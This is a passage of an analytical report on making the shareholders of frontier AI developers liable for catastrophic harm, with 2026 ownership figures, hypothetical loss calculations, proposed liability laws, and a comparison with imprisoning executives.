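Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The sale was the largest stock market listing in history and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (WLRN, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). The shares opened 34% higher, which briefly took the valuation above $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). By the start of December, the valuation had fallen to about $1.4 trillion (Exame, *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões*, 2026).

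OpenAI is still private. It applied to go public in June 2026 but has postponed the listing until the first half of 2027. It is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors had paid in $11 billion by early November, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, and the round was still open in December.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has merged with his rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That valuation includes the rocket business, so it doesn't show what xAI would be worth alone.

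| Developer | Listed? | Latest valuation | Largest known holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, since November 2026 | About $1.4 trillion | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4% |
| OpenAI | No | $1.25 trillion, in an unfinished round | Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation about 26%, SoftBank about 12% |
| xAI | Yes, as part of SpaceX since June 2026 | $1.765 trillion for all of SpaceX at listing | SpaceX's shareholders |

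The Anthropic figures come from the company's final prospectus, as reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. Microsoft's share of OpenAI comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. The other OpenAI percentages come from a leaked shareholder list described in Longport's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure*. The list also gives Amazon 4.66%, Nvidia 3.47%, and current and former employees about 20%. Its origin is uncertain, but its figure for Microsoft agrees with The Decoder's.

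Some technology companies invest in more than one frontier developer. Amazon and Nvidia own parts of OpenAI, to which they committed $50 billion and $30 billion respectively in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Amazon is also Anthropic's largest outside shareholder. Microsoft and Nvidia committed $5 billion and $10 billion respectively to Anthropic in late 2025 (Nolan, 2026).

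The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls OpenAI and holds about a quarter of its shares. Investment funds such as Coatue and T. Rowe Price have also invested. Private investors put more than $3 billion into OpenAI's March 2026 round through banks, according to finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie als Massstab* (2026). Banks commonly pool such customers in a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up only to hold the shares. If they did so here, OpenAI's list of shareholders would include the vehicle but not the people who invested through it.

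Foreign owners of frontier AI developers include SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that joined OpenAI's latest funding round. Humain, a Saudi Arabian AI company, put $3 billion into xAI and expected its stake to become SpaceX shares, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

### Google and Meta

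Google and Meta also train frontier models, but they do it inside listed groups that earn most of their money from advertising, which affects how much value would be left after a disaster. A specialised developer's value consists mainly of the profits investors expect from its models. Those profits could vanish if customers left or a government banned the models, while Google would still own its search engine.

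Suppose a group is worth $3 trillion and its other businesses are still worth $2.2 trillion after its AI model does $2 trillion of harm. The group can pay the victims in full by selling or borrowing against those businesses. Its shareholders lose most of what they invested, but they owe nothing more, with or without the pro rata rule. The rule would matter only in a larger disaster. If the harm were $10 trillion, the group would leave $7.8 trillion unpaid, and its shareholders would owe $2.60 for every dollar of shares they had held.

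If a corporate group put its AI work into a subsidiary with few assets to limit its losses, the parent would still owe the unpaid damages under the pro rata rule.

### A hypothetical $2 trillion disaster

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion releases a model that causes $2 trillion of harm, and the courts hold the developer liable for the full amount. Its business collapses, leaving it with $200 billion to pay the damages. These figures are invented to show how the losses would be divided. Nobody knows how likely such a disaster is.

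Under limited liability, the victims get 10 cents for each dollar of harm. Under the pro rata rule, the shareholders owe the remaining $1.8 trillion. Since their shares were worth $1 trillion before the disaster, they owe $1.80 for each dollar of stock they held. The second column repeats the calculation for $10 trillion of harm, about a third of what the American economy produces in a year.

| | $2 trillion of harm | $10 trillion of harm |
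|---|---|---|
| Excess liability | $1.8 trillion | $9.8 trillion |
| Owed per dollar of shares held | $1.80 | $9.80 |
| Owed by a holder of 10% | $180 billion | $980 billion |
| Total loss of a fund with 0.5% of its assets in the shares | 1.4% | 5.4% |

The fund's total loss includes the value of its shares in the developer, which become worthless. In the smaller disaster, it loses 0.5% of its assets on the shares and pays another 0.9% in damages. A person with $100,000 in the fund would lose $1,400, or $5,400 in the larger disaster.

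Hansmann and Kraakman assume that excess liability will rarely exceed five times a listed company's value. The excess liability from the smaller disaster is well below that level, and that from the larger one is almost twice as high as it.

The fund would also lose money indirectly, because it probably owns shares in the technology companies too. Suppose 5% of its assets are in a $3 trillion company that owns 10% of the developer. In the smaller disaster, that company loses its $100 billion stake and pays $180 billion, a total of about 9% of its value, which costs the fund another 0.5% of its assets. In the larger one, the company loses 36% of its value and the fund's total loss rises to about 7%. These figures leave out the damage that a $10 trillion disaster would do to every other company the fund owns.

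### Who could pay

Ownership of the developers is concentrated, which would make much of the liability easy to collect. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, so a trustee could pursue that share of any damages Anthropic couldn't pay by suing two companies.

Whether the owners have the money is another matter. The table divides the hypothetical bill among owners roughly like those on OpenAI's leaked list.

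| Owner | Share | Owes after $2 trillion of harm | Owes after $10 trillion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| American technology companies | 35% | $630 billion | $3.43 trillion |
| Foundation | 26% | $468 billion | $2.55 trillion |
| Employees | 20% | $360 billion | $1.96 trillion |
| Foreign investors | 12% | $216 billion | $1.18 trillion |
| Investment funds and others | 7% | $126 billion | $0.69 trillion |

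If each of the technology companies is worth about $3 trillion, they could probably pay the $630 billion by borrowing or selling new shares. The funds could pay too. The foundation couldn't, because most of its wealth was in the developer's shares, which are now worthless. Employees could pay very little. If the foreign investors also paid nothing, the victims would collect $756 billion of the $1.8 trillion, or 42%. With the company's $200 billion, they would recover 48% of their losses, instead of the 10% they would recover from the company alone.

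Even the technology companies could not pay their share of a $10 trillion disaster. One that owned 27% of the developer would owe about $2.6 trillion, nearly its whole value before the disaster. It would have to raise the money by selling assets while every other shareholder was doing the same. Its own shareholders would owe whatever it couldn't pay, which would pass much of the bill back to the index funds.

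Collecting even 42% of the excess would affect incentives as well as compensation. Suppose a safety measure would cut the yearly chance of the $2 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. Under limited liability, shareholders would lose $1 trillion in the disaster, so the measure would save them an average of $1 billion a year. If they also had to pay the full excess, it would save them $2.8 billion. If they expected the courts to collect only $756 billion of the excess, it would save them about $1.8 billion. A measure costing $1.5 billion a year would then be worth buying under the rule, but not under limited liability, even though most of the excess went unpaid.

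A developer worth $1 trillion already has a lot to lose, and the rule adds least to its incentive to avoid harm when the harm is smaller than the company's value. Evans and Gilpatric found that the existing incentive is weaker at a company that might fail anyway. This is a bigger concern at OpenAI, which had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its most recent quarter, compared with $567 million at Anthropic, according to Exame.

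Employees would respond differently. An engineer with $2 million of shares and $500,000 of other savings would owe $3.6 million after the smaller disaster, but she could lose at most $2.5 million, only a quarter more than the $2 million she could lose under limited liability. The rule might still change her behaviour, because it would put her savings outside the company at risk, and people who build the models are well placed to notice that one is dangerous.

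### Shares without votes

Anthropic separates ownership from control more sharply than most listed companies do. Its founders hold a special class of shares that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no right to profits, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes.

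Under the pro rata rule, Amazon and Google would owe 28% of the excess, although they can't elect any directors. The founders would owe only for their ordinary shares, because their special share is not a claim on the company's profits.

Under controller liability, by contrast, the founders at Anthropic and the foundation at OpenAI would be liable, and neither could pay more than a small fraction of $1.8 trillion. Amazon, Google and perhaps Microsoft would owe nothing. LoPucki and Mendelson designed controller liability for parent companies that dominate their subsidiaries, where one company usually has both the control and the money. At Anthropic and OpenAI, different parties have the control and the money, so the pro rata rule would raise far more for victims.

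It is less obvious that holding investors without votes liable would make the models safer. Hansmann and Kraakman rely on the share price to influence managers, but a fall in the price can't cause Anthropic's founders to lose a vote. It would affect them mainly by reducing the value of their own shares and making it harder for the company to raise money.

Amazon and Google can also put pressure on Anthropic through their business with it. They supply much of its computing power, and sales through cloud marketplaces such as theirs brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. An investor who might owe $180 billion could insist on independent safety tests before selling a new model to its cloud customers. Lenders in the Apex Oil case seem to have used similar bargaining power to change polluters' behaviour.

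But Amazon and Google also sell models that compete with those of the developers they fund. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships when she ran the Federal Trade Commission, says the stakes create deep conflicts of interest. The companies could use a safety demand to delay a rival's product, and a regulator would have trouble telling whether the demand was sincere.

### Amazon's convertible notes

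Amazon also holds Anthropic notes that convert into shares. It may convert them only while its stake is no more than 12%, a limit it chose not to waive for the listing. Converting them all would raise its stake from 14.6% to 23.6%. In the hypothetical $2 trillion disaster, an investor in this position would owe $263 billion for its shares alone, or $425 billion if a court counted the notes as shares.

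Hansmann and Kraakman would have courts count such securities when a company had issued them to escape liability. Anthropic's notes don't fit that description, since they predate any such rule and an investor might want notes because lenders are paid before shareholders if the company fails. A court would probably not count them, and Amazon would keep the chance of a large gain without a matching share of the liability. A legislature could avoid this argument by stating in advance that convertible notes count as shares in dangerous industries, but it would have to decide whether to include notes that the holder has no current right to convert.

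The 1991 proposal would also put suppliers ahead of accident victims, and AI developers can owe suppliers a great deal. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic has about $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing. At least $121.3 billion of that is due to Google and $110 billion to Amazon over the next decade or so. If a bankrupt developer broke contracts like these, its suppliers could claim damages, and their claims might use up the whole $200 billion. The shareholders would then owe the victims the full $2 trillion.

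Some companies would be both suppliers and shareholders, so some of the money they paid as shareholders would come back to them as suppliers. But a supplier that owned no shares would be paid in full while the victims waited. For AI developers, there is a good case for ranking victims at least level with suppliers, as they are now.

### Victims need a judgment first

Shareholders would owe nothing unless the victims won a tort case, and the victims could easily lose. Negligence is hard to prove when the developer holds the evidence of how it trained and tested a model and there are few settled standards for judging that work. If a criminal used the model to make a weapon, the developer could argue that the criminal caused the harm. American courts also generally refuse damages for financial losses to people who suffered no injury or property damage, so if an AI system shut down the banks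 for a week, courts might never award damages for most of the losses.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a bill to remove some of these obstacles. State legislatures could adopt the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* as written or adapt it. It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes any of these:

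- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injury to at least 500
- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The bill covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. They could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted on its own. If one developer adapted another's model, the victims could collect full damages from either. A developer that released its model for anyone to download would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes.

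The Future of Life Institute compares frontier AI development with blasting and storing explosives, for which courts already impose strict liability, in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), its summary of the bill. It argues that no victim can prove carelessness that happened out of sight inside a laboratory.

The bill would not make ordinary investors liable. It excludes a "passive investor, lender, licensor" or board member unless that person has day-to-day managerial authority over how the company develops, trains, evaluates or releases its models. Google would be liable for its own models but not, as a shareholder, for Anthropic's. The bill doesn't require developers to buy insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets. In the hypothetical disaster, victims would win a $2 trillion judgment more easily than they can today, but they would collect only $200 billion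 of it.

Joint liability among developers would help a little. If a start-up with $1 billion adapted a model that a large company had released, and the adapted model did $50 billion of foreseeable harm, the victims could make the large company pay. Joint liability wouldn't help if the start-up had built the model from scratch.

The exclusion could also discourage investors from taking an interest in safety. An investor that put its own staff in charge of a developer's evaluations might acquire the managerial authority that makes it liable, while an uninvolved investor would not be liable. The pro rata rule does not create this disincentive, because an investor owes the same whether or not it gets involved.

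The bill and the pro rata rule would work well together, because strict liability makes judgments easier to win and shareholder liability makes them easier to collect. But a state that adopted both would face Alexander's objection about jurisdiction, which the institute avoided by leaving shareholders out.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed another way to deal with disasters too large for a developer to pay for. In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that courts should impose punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. This would charge the developer for the risk while it could still pay.

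Suppose a developer's carelessness creates a one in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $10 billion, and a one in ten chance of a smaller accident that does $1 billion of harm. If the court adds $100 billion of punitive damages to the smaller accident, the developer expects to pay an extra $10 billion, the same as the expected loss from the disaster. It then has a reason to prevent the disaster even though it could never pay for the damage.

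This approach has a large advantage over the pro rata rule. Because the developer pays before the disaster, the approach works even if the damages would exceed all the shareholders' wealth or no court would be left to hear the claims. If the company can afford the $100 billion, nobody has to collect from shareholders.

The size of the award would depend on an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the right award is $10 billion, and if it is one in 100, the right award is $1 trillion. Expert witnesses could easily disagree by a factor of 100.

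American law would need to change as well. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would drop in these cases. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would satisfy the Constitution, and the award in the example is 100 times the actual damages.

Some disasters may come without a near miss. Others may follow near misses that the developer kept quiet about, since the threat of a $100 billion penalty is a strong reason not to report them. Che and Spier's objection to extra damages also applies, because a developer that fears such damages has more reason to move its assets out of reach. The pro rata rule would remove much of that incentive, and it would make shareholders liable for the part of an award that a small developer couldn't pay. Weil also favours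 compulsory insurance.

### Proposals to cap liability

AI Productivity's *OpenAI Endorses Bill to Cap AI Liability for Mass Deaths* reports that OpenAI supports a bill that would instead cap developers' liability for catastrophes, including ones that kill many people. The anonymous article says the bill is in Congress but gives neither its name nor the amount of the cap, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI endorsed.

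Any low cap on a developer's liability would make shareholder liability irrelevant. If the law capped liability for the hypothetical disaster at $10 billion, the developer could pay that from its remaining $200 billion, and its shareholders would owe nothing. The victims would recover half a cent on the dollar. American nuclear law also caps liability, but it requires reactor operators to buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident. A cap without those requirements would shift the loss to the victims.

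No published proposal appears to apply the 1991 rule to AI developers. The institute leaves passive investors out, Weil relies on punitive damages and insurance, and LoPucki's controller liability is meant for every industry. Economists also don't seem to have estimated how the rule would affect AI developers' share prices or spending. The effects on funding, insurance and location therefore have to be inferred from the older evidence and from what is known about these companies.

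### Funding

How much more investors would charge depends mostly on how likely they think a disaster is. If the $2 trillion disaster had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, shareholders would owe an average of $1.8 billion a year, or 0.18% of the developer's value. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in November. An extra 0.18% on that sum would be about $190 million a year, which would hardly have stopped the fundraising. If the chance were 1% a year, the extra cost would be nearly $2 billion a year. Investors would probably want more than these averages, because they can't spread the risk of a disaster that hurts all their investments at once.

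Limited liability lets investors largely ignore how likely a disaster is and how much harm it would do. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's 335-page application to list acknowledged that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A buyer at $83 a share could lose at most $83 a share, whether a disaster did $1 trillion of harm or $10 trillion. Under the pro rata rule, buyers would have had a reason to ask how likely each of those outcomes was.

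Investors might disagree about the risk of a catastrophe. Those who thought it negligible would pay the most for the shares, so the price could reflect the opinions of the most optimistic investors. The developer would then face less pressure than the average investor's estimate would justify.

The rule would hurt some developers more than others. OpenAI is spending billions of dollars a month and has already had difficulty finishing a funding round at a reduced price. Start-ups would have the most trouble raising money. If one worth $10 billion caused $2 trillion of harm and had nothing left, its investors would owe $200 for every dollar of shares they held. That would bankrupt a venture capital fund, and the fund's own investors, often pension funds and universities, would owe the rest. Many would stop investing in such companies.

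This could leave frontier AI to Google, Meta and a few others that can afford to pay for harm their models cause. Hansmann and Kraakman would consider it a success if owners who can't pay left the industry, but people who worry about a handful of companies controlling powerful AI would not. Investors might also abandon the kind of project Hou describes, whose benefits go mostly to outsiders. A government would struggle to pay for those benefits directly, because medical discoveries and other gains from AI are hard to predict and even harder to price.

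The Canadian income trusts raised more outside money once their investors gained limited liability, so it is fairly clear that unlimited liability would reduce outside investment, but not by how much. Now that Anthropic and SpaceX have listed, researchers could at least measure how their share prices respond when a legislature advances or rejects a liability bill, as Akey and Appel did for parent companies after the *Bestfoods* hearing.

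### Insurance

AI developers may not be able to buy enough insurance to protect their shareholders from large damages claims. Anthropic acknowledged in its IPO filing that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurers are also adding broad AI exclusions to their ordinary policies, while a small market for specialised cover develops.

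Shareholders would in effect become the insurers of last resort. They have far more money than the insurance industry, and a lower share price would compensate them for the risk. The insurance industry's limited funds would also constrain policies that covered small investors' bills, because those policies would all pay out after the same disaster.

Shareholders can't easily inspect a model. An insurer covering even $1 billion of the loss could require tests and raise the premium if a developer refused. A legislature could therefore combine unlimited liability with compulsory insurance for the first part of any loss, and have the insurer's findings shared with the shareholders, who would pay the rest. That would work only if insurers learned to judge the danger, and they have no record of past disasters to learn from.

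### Moving abroad

A developer could try to escape the rule by moving abroad, but that would be expensive for a company like Anthropic, whose customers often buy through American cloud companies and whose largest shareholders are American. Moving within the United States would gain it little, because a state law like the institute's applies wherever the developer is, as long as the harm reaches that state's residents or people there can use the model.

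Shares in an AI developer could move beyond the reach of American courts much more easily than the company could. Sovereign investors already hold or are buying stakes in AI developers, and they would be among the hardest shareholders to collect from. American courts can generally hear commercial claims against foreign states, but the law limits which of those states' assets a creditor may seize. Sovereign investors are therefore ready buyers for the risky shares that Grundfest predicts would end up with owners whom courts can't reach.

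Such buyers would struggle to absorb developers worth more than $1 trillion, though. Foreign investors would need about $350 billion to buy the 35% of the hypothetical developer that American technology companies own. Amazon and Google might also lose influence over a large customer if they sold. Smaller developers could find offshore owners much more easily.

Hansmann and Kraakman's floor of 60% reachable shareholders would not ensure that shareholders could pay, because it measures only where they are. On OpenAI's leaked shareholder list, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the foundation hold just over 60% between them, so OpenAI might meet the floor without counting anyone else. But the foundation would have almost nothing to pay with after a disaster. For AI developers, a legislature would need to test what the shareholders could pay if the developer's own shares became worthless.

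The rule would be harder to enforce against investors in foreign developers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was close to raising $12 billion in October 2026, Nairametrics reports. An American law could not make its shareholders pay without help from Chinese courts. The ban or bond that Hansmann and Kraakman suggested would work for a foreign chemical company that wanted to build a plant in Illinois, but anyone can download a model that a foreign developer has released publicly. If the rule made American developers more cautious and their customers switched to such models, some of the risk would remain and victims would have nobody to collect damages from.

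## Shareholder liability and imprisonment of executives compared

Imprisonment avoids the hardest problems of the pro rata rule, because a court can imprison an executive who has no money left and doesn't have to trace thousands of shareholders. But prosecutors must prove that a particular person committed a crime, and a prison sentence doesn't compensate the victims. The table compares the two remedies under American law.

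| | Pro rata shareholder liability | Prison for executives |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears it | Everyone who owned shares on the liability date | Individuals whom prosecutors can convict |
| What they know and control | Often very little, except for parent companies and founders | Usually a lot |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Fault | The company's carelessness, or none under strict liability | Usually the executive's own knowledge, recklessness or carelessness |
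| Who else can absorb it | Insurers | Nobody, though the company can pay her more for running the risk |
| What victims receive | Whatever the courts collect | Nothing, unless the court also orders restitution |
| Signal before any harm | A lower share price, which anyone can see | None that outsiders can see |
| Where it runs out | The shareholders' reachable wealth | The executive's remaining years |

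### Proof and fault

A 70% chance that carelessness caused a chemical leak is enough for the victims to win a civil case but not for a criminal conviction. Prosecutors also need evidence against an individual. Perhaps an engineer knew that a valve was corroded, a shift manager knew that the alarm was off, and a finance director had cut the repair budget without knowing either fact. None of them may have committed a crime. In a civil case the victims can rely on all these failures, because the company is liable for what all its employees did.

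Legislators can make executives easier to convict by not requiring proof of what they knew. Under American food and drug law, an executive who had the power to prevent a violation can be guilty without knowing about it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld such a conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 over rats in a warehouse. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for a father and son whose egg farms had caused a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that they knew the eggs were contaminated. Courts accept such convictions partly because the penalties are small, with a maximum sentence of one year for that offence. A legislature that wanted to jail executives for decades would almost certainly have to require proof of knowledge.

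Imprisonment is poorly suited to honest mistakes. An executive who sincerely believed that a new technology was safe has probably committed no serious crime, however many people it kills. Under strict liability, her company's shareholders would still owe damages.

### What a prison sentence is worth as a deterrent

An executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to anyone else. Directors' and officers' insurance commonly pays for their defence, but not for the consequences of a crime after a conviction. This makes prison frightening, but also wasteful for society. If shareholders pay $10 million in damages, most of it goes to the victims, whereas nobody gains the ten years an executive loses in prison, and taxpayers pay to keep her there.

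Whether the threat of prison makes a company safer depends heavily on the chance of conviction. In the earlier example, a $20 million safety measure would halve a 1% risk of an accident that bankrupts a $1 billion company. An executive who owns 1% of the shares would bear $200,000 of the cost, while the lower risk to her $10 million of shares would save her only $50,000 on average. She will buy the measure only if reducing her risk of prison is worth at least another $150,000 to her. If prosecutors convict one executive in 20 after such accidents, she would have to dread the sentence as much as losing $600 million. If they convict one in two, that figure falls to $60 million. Under the pro rata rule, she would want the measure if she had more than $30 million besides her shares.

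An executive with a fixed salary and no shares pays nothing for the measure. Even a slight fear of prison would give her a reason to have the company buy it, and also to have it buy a $500 million measure that achieves no more. The same threat can be too weak for one executive and too strong for another, depending on how much of the company each owns.

Prison also reaches its maximum as a penalty at a much smaller scale of harm than the loss of shareholders' wealth does. Courts already impose sentences of several decades for frauds that contribute to a handful of deaths, so they could add little for a million deaths. A 60-year-old executive has no more to lose from a 60-year sentence than from a 40-year one. Federal prosecutors also generally have five years to bring charges, while a disease like asbestosis can take decades to appear.

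### Making officers pay damages

Executives could instead owe damages. The cost would then fall on people who know the company's risks, and the victims would receive the money. Hansmann and Kraakman consider a rule that makes directors or controlling officers owe whatever the company can't pay. They think it would work well for a small firm that can insure, because the managers would make sure the firm bought insurance. For large or uninsurable risks, they rank it below shareholder liability. They expect cautious managers to resign or overspend on safety, and companies to find managers with little to lose.

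Suppose a company runs a 1% risk each year of doing $500 million of uninsured harm, and hires a manager who is personally liable for it but has only $2 million. The expected harm is $5 million a year, but the manager's expected loss is only $20,000. Shareholders could raise his salary by several times that amount and still leave almost the whole cost with the victims.

Another version would make managers liable only if they had failed to buy adequate insurance. Hansmann and Kraakman object that where insurance is hard to get, requiring it would lead some firms to close and others to insure so heavily that they became careless. Excusing firms that couldn't get it would mean the rule had no effect on the companies most likely to leave victims with huge losses. Courts also could not easily judge what was adequate by looking at other firms, because companies insure for the amounts victims are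 likely to accept in a settlement, and victims settle for less when a company has little insurance.

In *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability* (2004), Glynn prefers holding officers liable to holding shareholders liable, and regards any law that removes shareholders' protection as politically hopeless. He would make a company's chief executive personally liable for all its torts. An officer with final authority over one area, such as a division head who answers to nobody on its operations, would be liable for torts in that area. Anyone else who ran the company in practice would also be liable. Outside directors, junior managers and ordinary shareholders would not be.

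Glynn does not expect these officers to pay often. A chief executive who might owe her company's unpaid damages would insist that it keep enough capital, buy insurance and promise to reimburse her. If the company had a controlling shareholder, she could also demand a guarantee from him, which would make his wealth available to cover the damages without changing shareholders' legal position. After an accident, the victims would turn to her property only once the company's assets, the guarantee and the insurance had run out. Even then, they would probably settle for less than everything she had.

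Glynn also answers the objection that managers may have little to lose. He argues that shareholders couldn't hire a figurehead, because whoever really ran the company would also be liable, and that anyone capable of running a large business soon becomes rich enough to have something to lose. To the objection that executives would be too cautious, he replies that top executives change jobs often and receive share options that reward risk. Akey and Appel later found that pollution rose most where executives' pay was sensitive to swings in the share price, which gives his argument some support.

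His rule has a clear advantage when harm appears slowly. Whoever ran the company at the time of the wrongful act stays liable after leaving, so a chief executive can't pass liability for buried waste on to her successor. She would also have a reason to ask her successors to keep the company insured.

The proposal is weakest where the excess liability is largest. If a company leaves $9 billion unpaid and its chief executive has $50 million, the victims can collect about half a cent on the dollar from her. Glynn concedes in a footnote that officers could not absorb catastrophic losses, but replies that such losses are uncommon. That is a reasonable defence of a general rule for companies, but those uncommon cases are the ones in which shareholder liability would add most. A listed company with no controlling shareholder also has no one who could sensibly give the chief executive a guarantee.

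Glynn thinks courts could adopt his rule without new legislation by extending the principle that makes employers liable for their employees' torts. The Supreme Court had already said in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003) that this principle ordinarily makes the company liable, not its officers or owners. State courts can depart from this in their own tort law, but they would be breaking with a well-established rule.

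### Capped liability and retrospective liability

An executive's liability can be limited. After the 2008 financial crisis, *Berle's Vision Beyond Shareholder Interests* (Hill and Painter, 2010) proposed making highly paid bankers liable for part of their bank's debts. Those earning more than $3 million a year would sign an agreement accepting this liability. Alternatively, the bank would pay everything above $1 million a year in stock whose holder must pay in more money if the bank fails, up to the stock's book value when issued. A banker who had received stock with a book value of $4 million would lose the stock and owe up to $4 million more. Under either arrangement, a banker could keep $1 million.

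Most Wall Street investment banks were partnerships until the 1980s. Partners sometimes gathered on the trading floor to discuss a big trade, and they took years to admit a new member because they were risking everything they owned on him. This history shows how shared liability can make colleagues watch each other, but it is not a clean test, because the banks' size, products and competitors also changed as they moved away from partnership.

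The proposal concerns a bank's debts, but a legislature could apply it to torts. This would avoid much of the argument over jurisdiction, because the executive would have accepted the liability in return for her pay. Hill and Painter cite *Broderick v. Rosner* (1935), in which the Supreme Court let New York's bank regulator sue New Jersey shareholders of a failed New York bank, despite a New Jersey law blocking such suits. The Court reasoned that the shareholders had accepted the obligation when they bought the stock. But because the executive's liability would be capped based on her pay, it would raise little for the victims of a disaster.

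A much harsher idea, prompted by alarm about AI, circulated online in September 2026. If an AI developer caused mass deaths, a legislature could declare it an "unlimited liability corporation". Victims could then take everything that its chief executive, finance director and other decision-makers owned. The law might also reach employees and shareholders. The immediate aim was to make executives realise that angry survivors might one day pass such a law.

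The American Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial, and a statute aimed at one company's executives would probably be one. Courts have accepted some general laws that impose civil liability for past conduct, such as CERCLA, which made companies pay to clean up waste they had dumped before Congress passed it. But an executive can easily dismiss a threat that depends on a future legislature, and the threat does nothing to discourage accidents too small to prompt legislation. Under Glynn's rule, she would face a definite liability today for accidents of every size.

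### Evidence on criminal penalties

Researchers have tried to measure whether punishment reduces corporate crime, but not whether jailing executives prevents disasters. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies. Punitive sanctions on their own had no significant deterrent effect. Regulatory policies such as inspections deterred companies, but not consistently across types of study. Only combinations of several measures had a consistent deterrent effect, which held for both individuals and companies.

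An earlier version of the review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), found 11 studies that correlated punishment with individuals' offending at a single point in time. The average correlation was 0.029 in the direction of deterrence, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Punishment would then account for less than a tenth of 1% of the differences in offending. For combined measures, the correlation was still small, at about 0.1 for individuals and slightly higher for companies.

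These results don't show that punishment fails. The true correlation for individuals could plausibly be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.14, a range that includes the effect of the combined measures. Simpson and colleagues count arrests, fines and the likelihood of prosecution as punitive sanctions, so their average is weak evidence about the effect of a ten-year sentence. Some of the studies asked people what they would do in a hypothetical situation, and the less rigorous designs tended to find stronger deterrence.

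Offenders also rarely expect to be punished. Simpson and colleagues note that the risk of detection is generally low and that fines are often smaller than the harm. Penalties that are seldom imposed would be expected to have a weak average effect, so the effect of more certain penalties remains an open question. While planning an update, Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) wrote in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* that relatively little was known about whether criminal prosecution works better than civil lawsuits or regulation. A legislature choosing between shareholder liability and imprisonment would need to answer a similar question.

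Glynn gives a more encouraging example. After the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which included criminal penalties, the amount of oil spilled in American waters fell by 81% while oil imports kept growing. The threat of prosecution evidently didn't drive shippers away. But the same law raised companies' civil liability and required tankers to have double hulls, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from fear of prison. The example fits the finding about combined measures better than a case for imprisonment alone.

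### Peanut Corporation of America

Peanut Corporation of America was a small private company run by its owner, Stewart Parnell. In 2008 and 2009, peanut products from its plant in Blakely, Georgia, caused more than 700 confirmed salmonella infections, and investigators linked nine deaths to the outbreak. The company had shipped food after tests found salmonella and had sent customers false certificates saying its products were clean. It went into liquidation in February 2009.

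Victims who claimed against the company shared about $12 million from its insurance. In 2015 a judge sentenced Parnell to 28 years in prison. His brother Michael, a food broker who had worked with the company, received 20 years, and its quality manager received five. Prosecutors proved fraud and the shipping of contaminated food, but charged nobody with the deaths. The sentences were so long largely because, under federal guidelines, sentences for fraud increase with the amount of money customers lost.

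If the pro rata rule had applied, Parnell would have owed most of what the company could not pay, and his victims would have needed only a judgment against the company to hold him liable. It is doubtful that they would have collected the full amount, since the owner of a failed food processor is unlikely to have tens of millions of dollars elsewhere. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, which puts the nine deaths alone at about $90 million. Another $5 million from the owners would have raised the victims' recovery from about 13% of that sum to 19%.

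Unlimited liability might have helped more before the outbreak. An owner whose house was at stake would have wanted more insurance, and an insurer selling it might have inspected the plant. But Parnell was already risking his whole business by shipping food that had failed its tests, and putting his other property at risk might not have changed his mind. Fear of a 28-year sentence might have stopped him, if he had known he could get one. Such sentences for food safety crimes were unheard of at the time, so his can deter only later executives.

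Even under unlimited liability, shareholders would not have had to cover some of the largest losses. Kellogg, which had bought peanut paste from the company, lost about $70 million recalling its products. Hansmann and Kraakman's rule would probably not let Kellogg collect from the shareholders, because it had a contract with the company and could have inspected the plant.

### Freedom Industries

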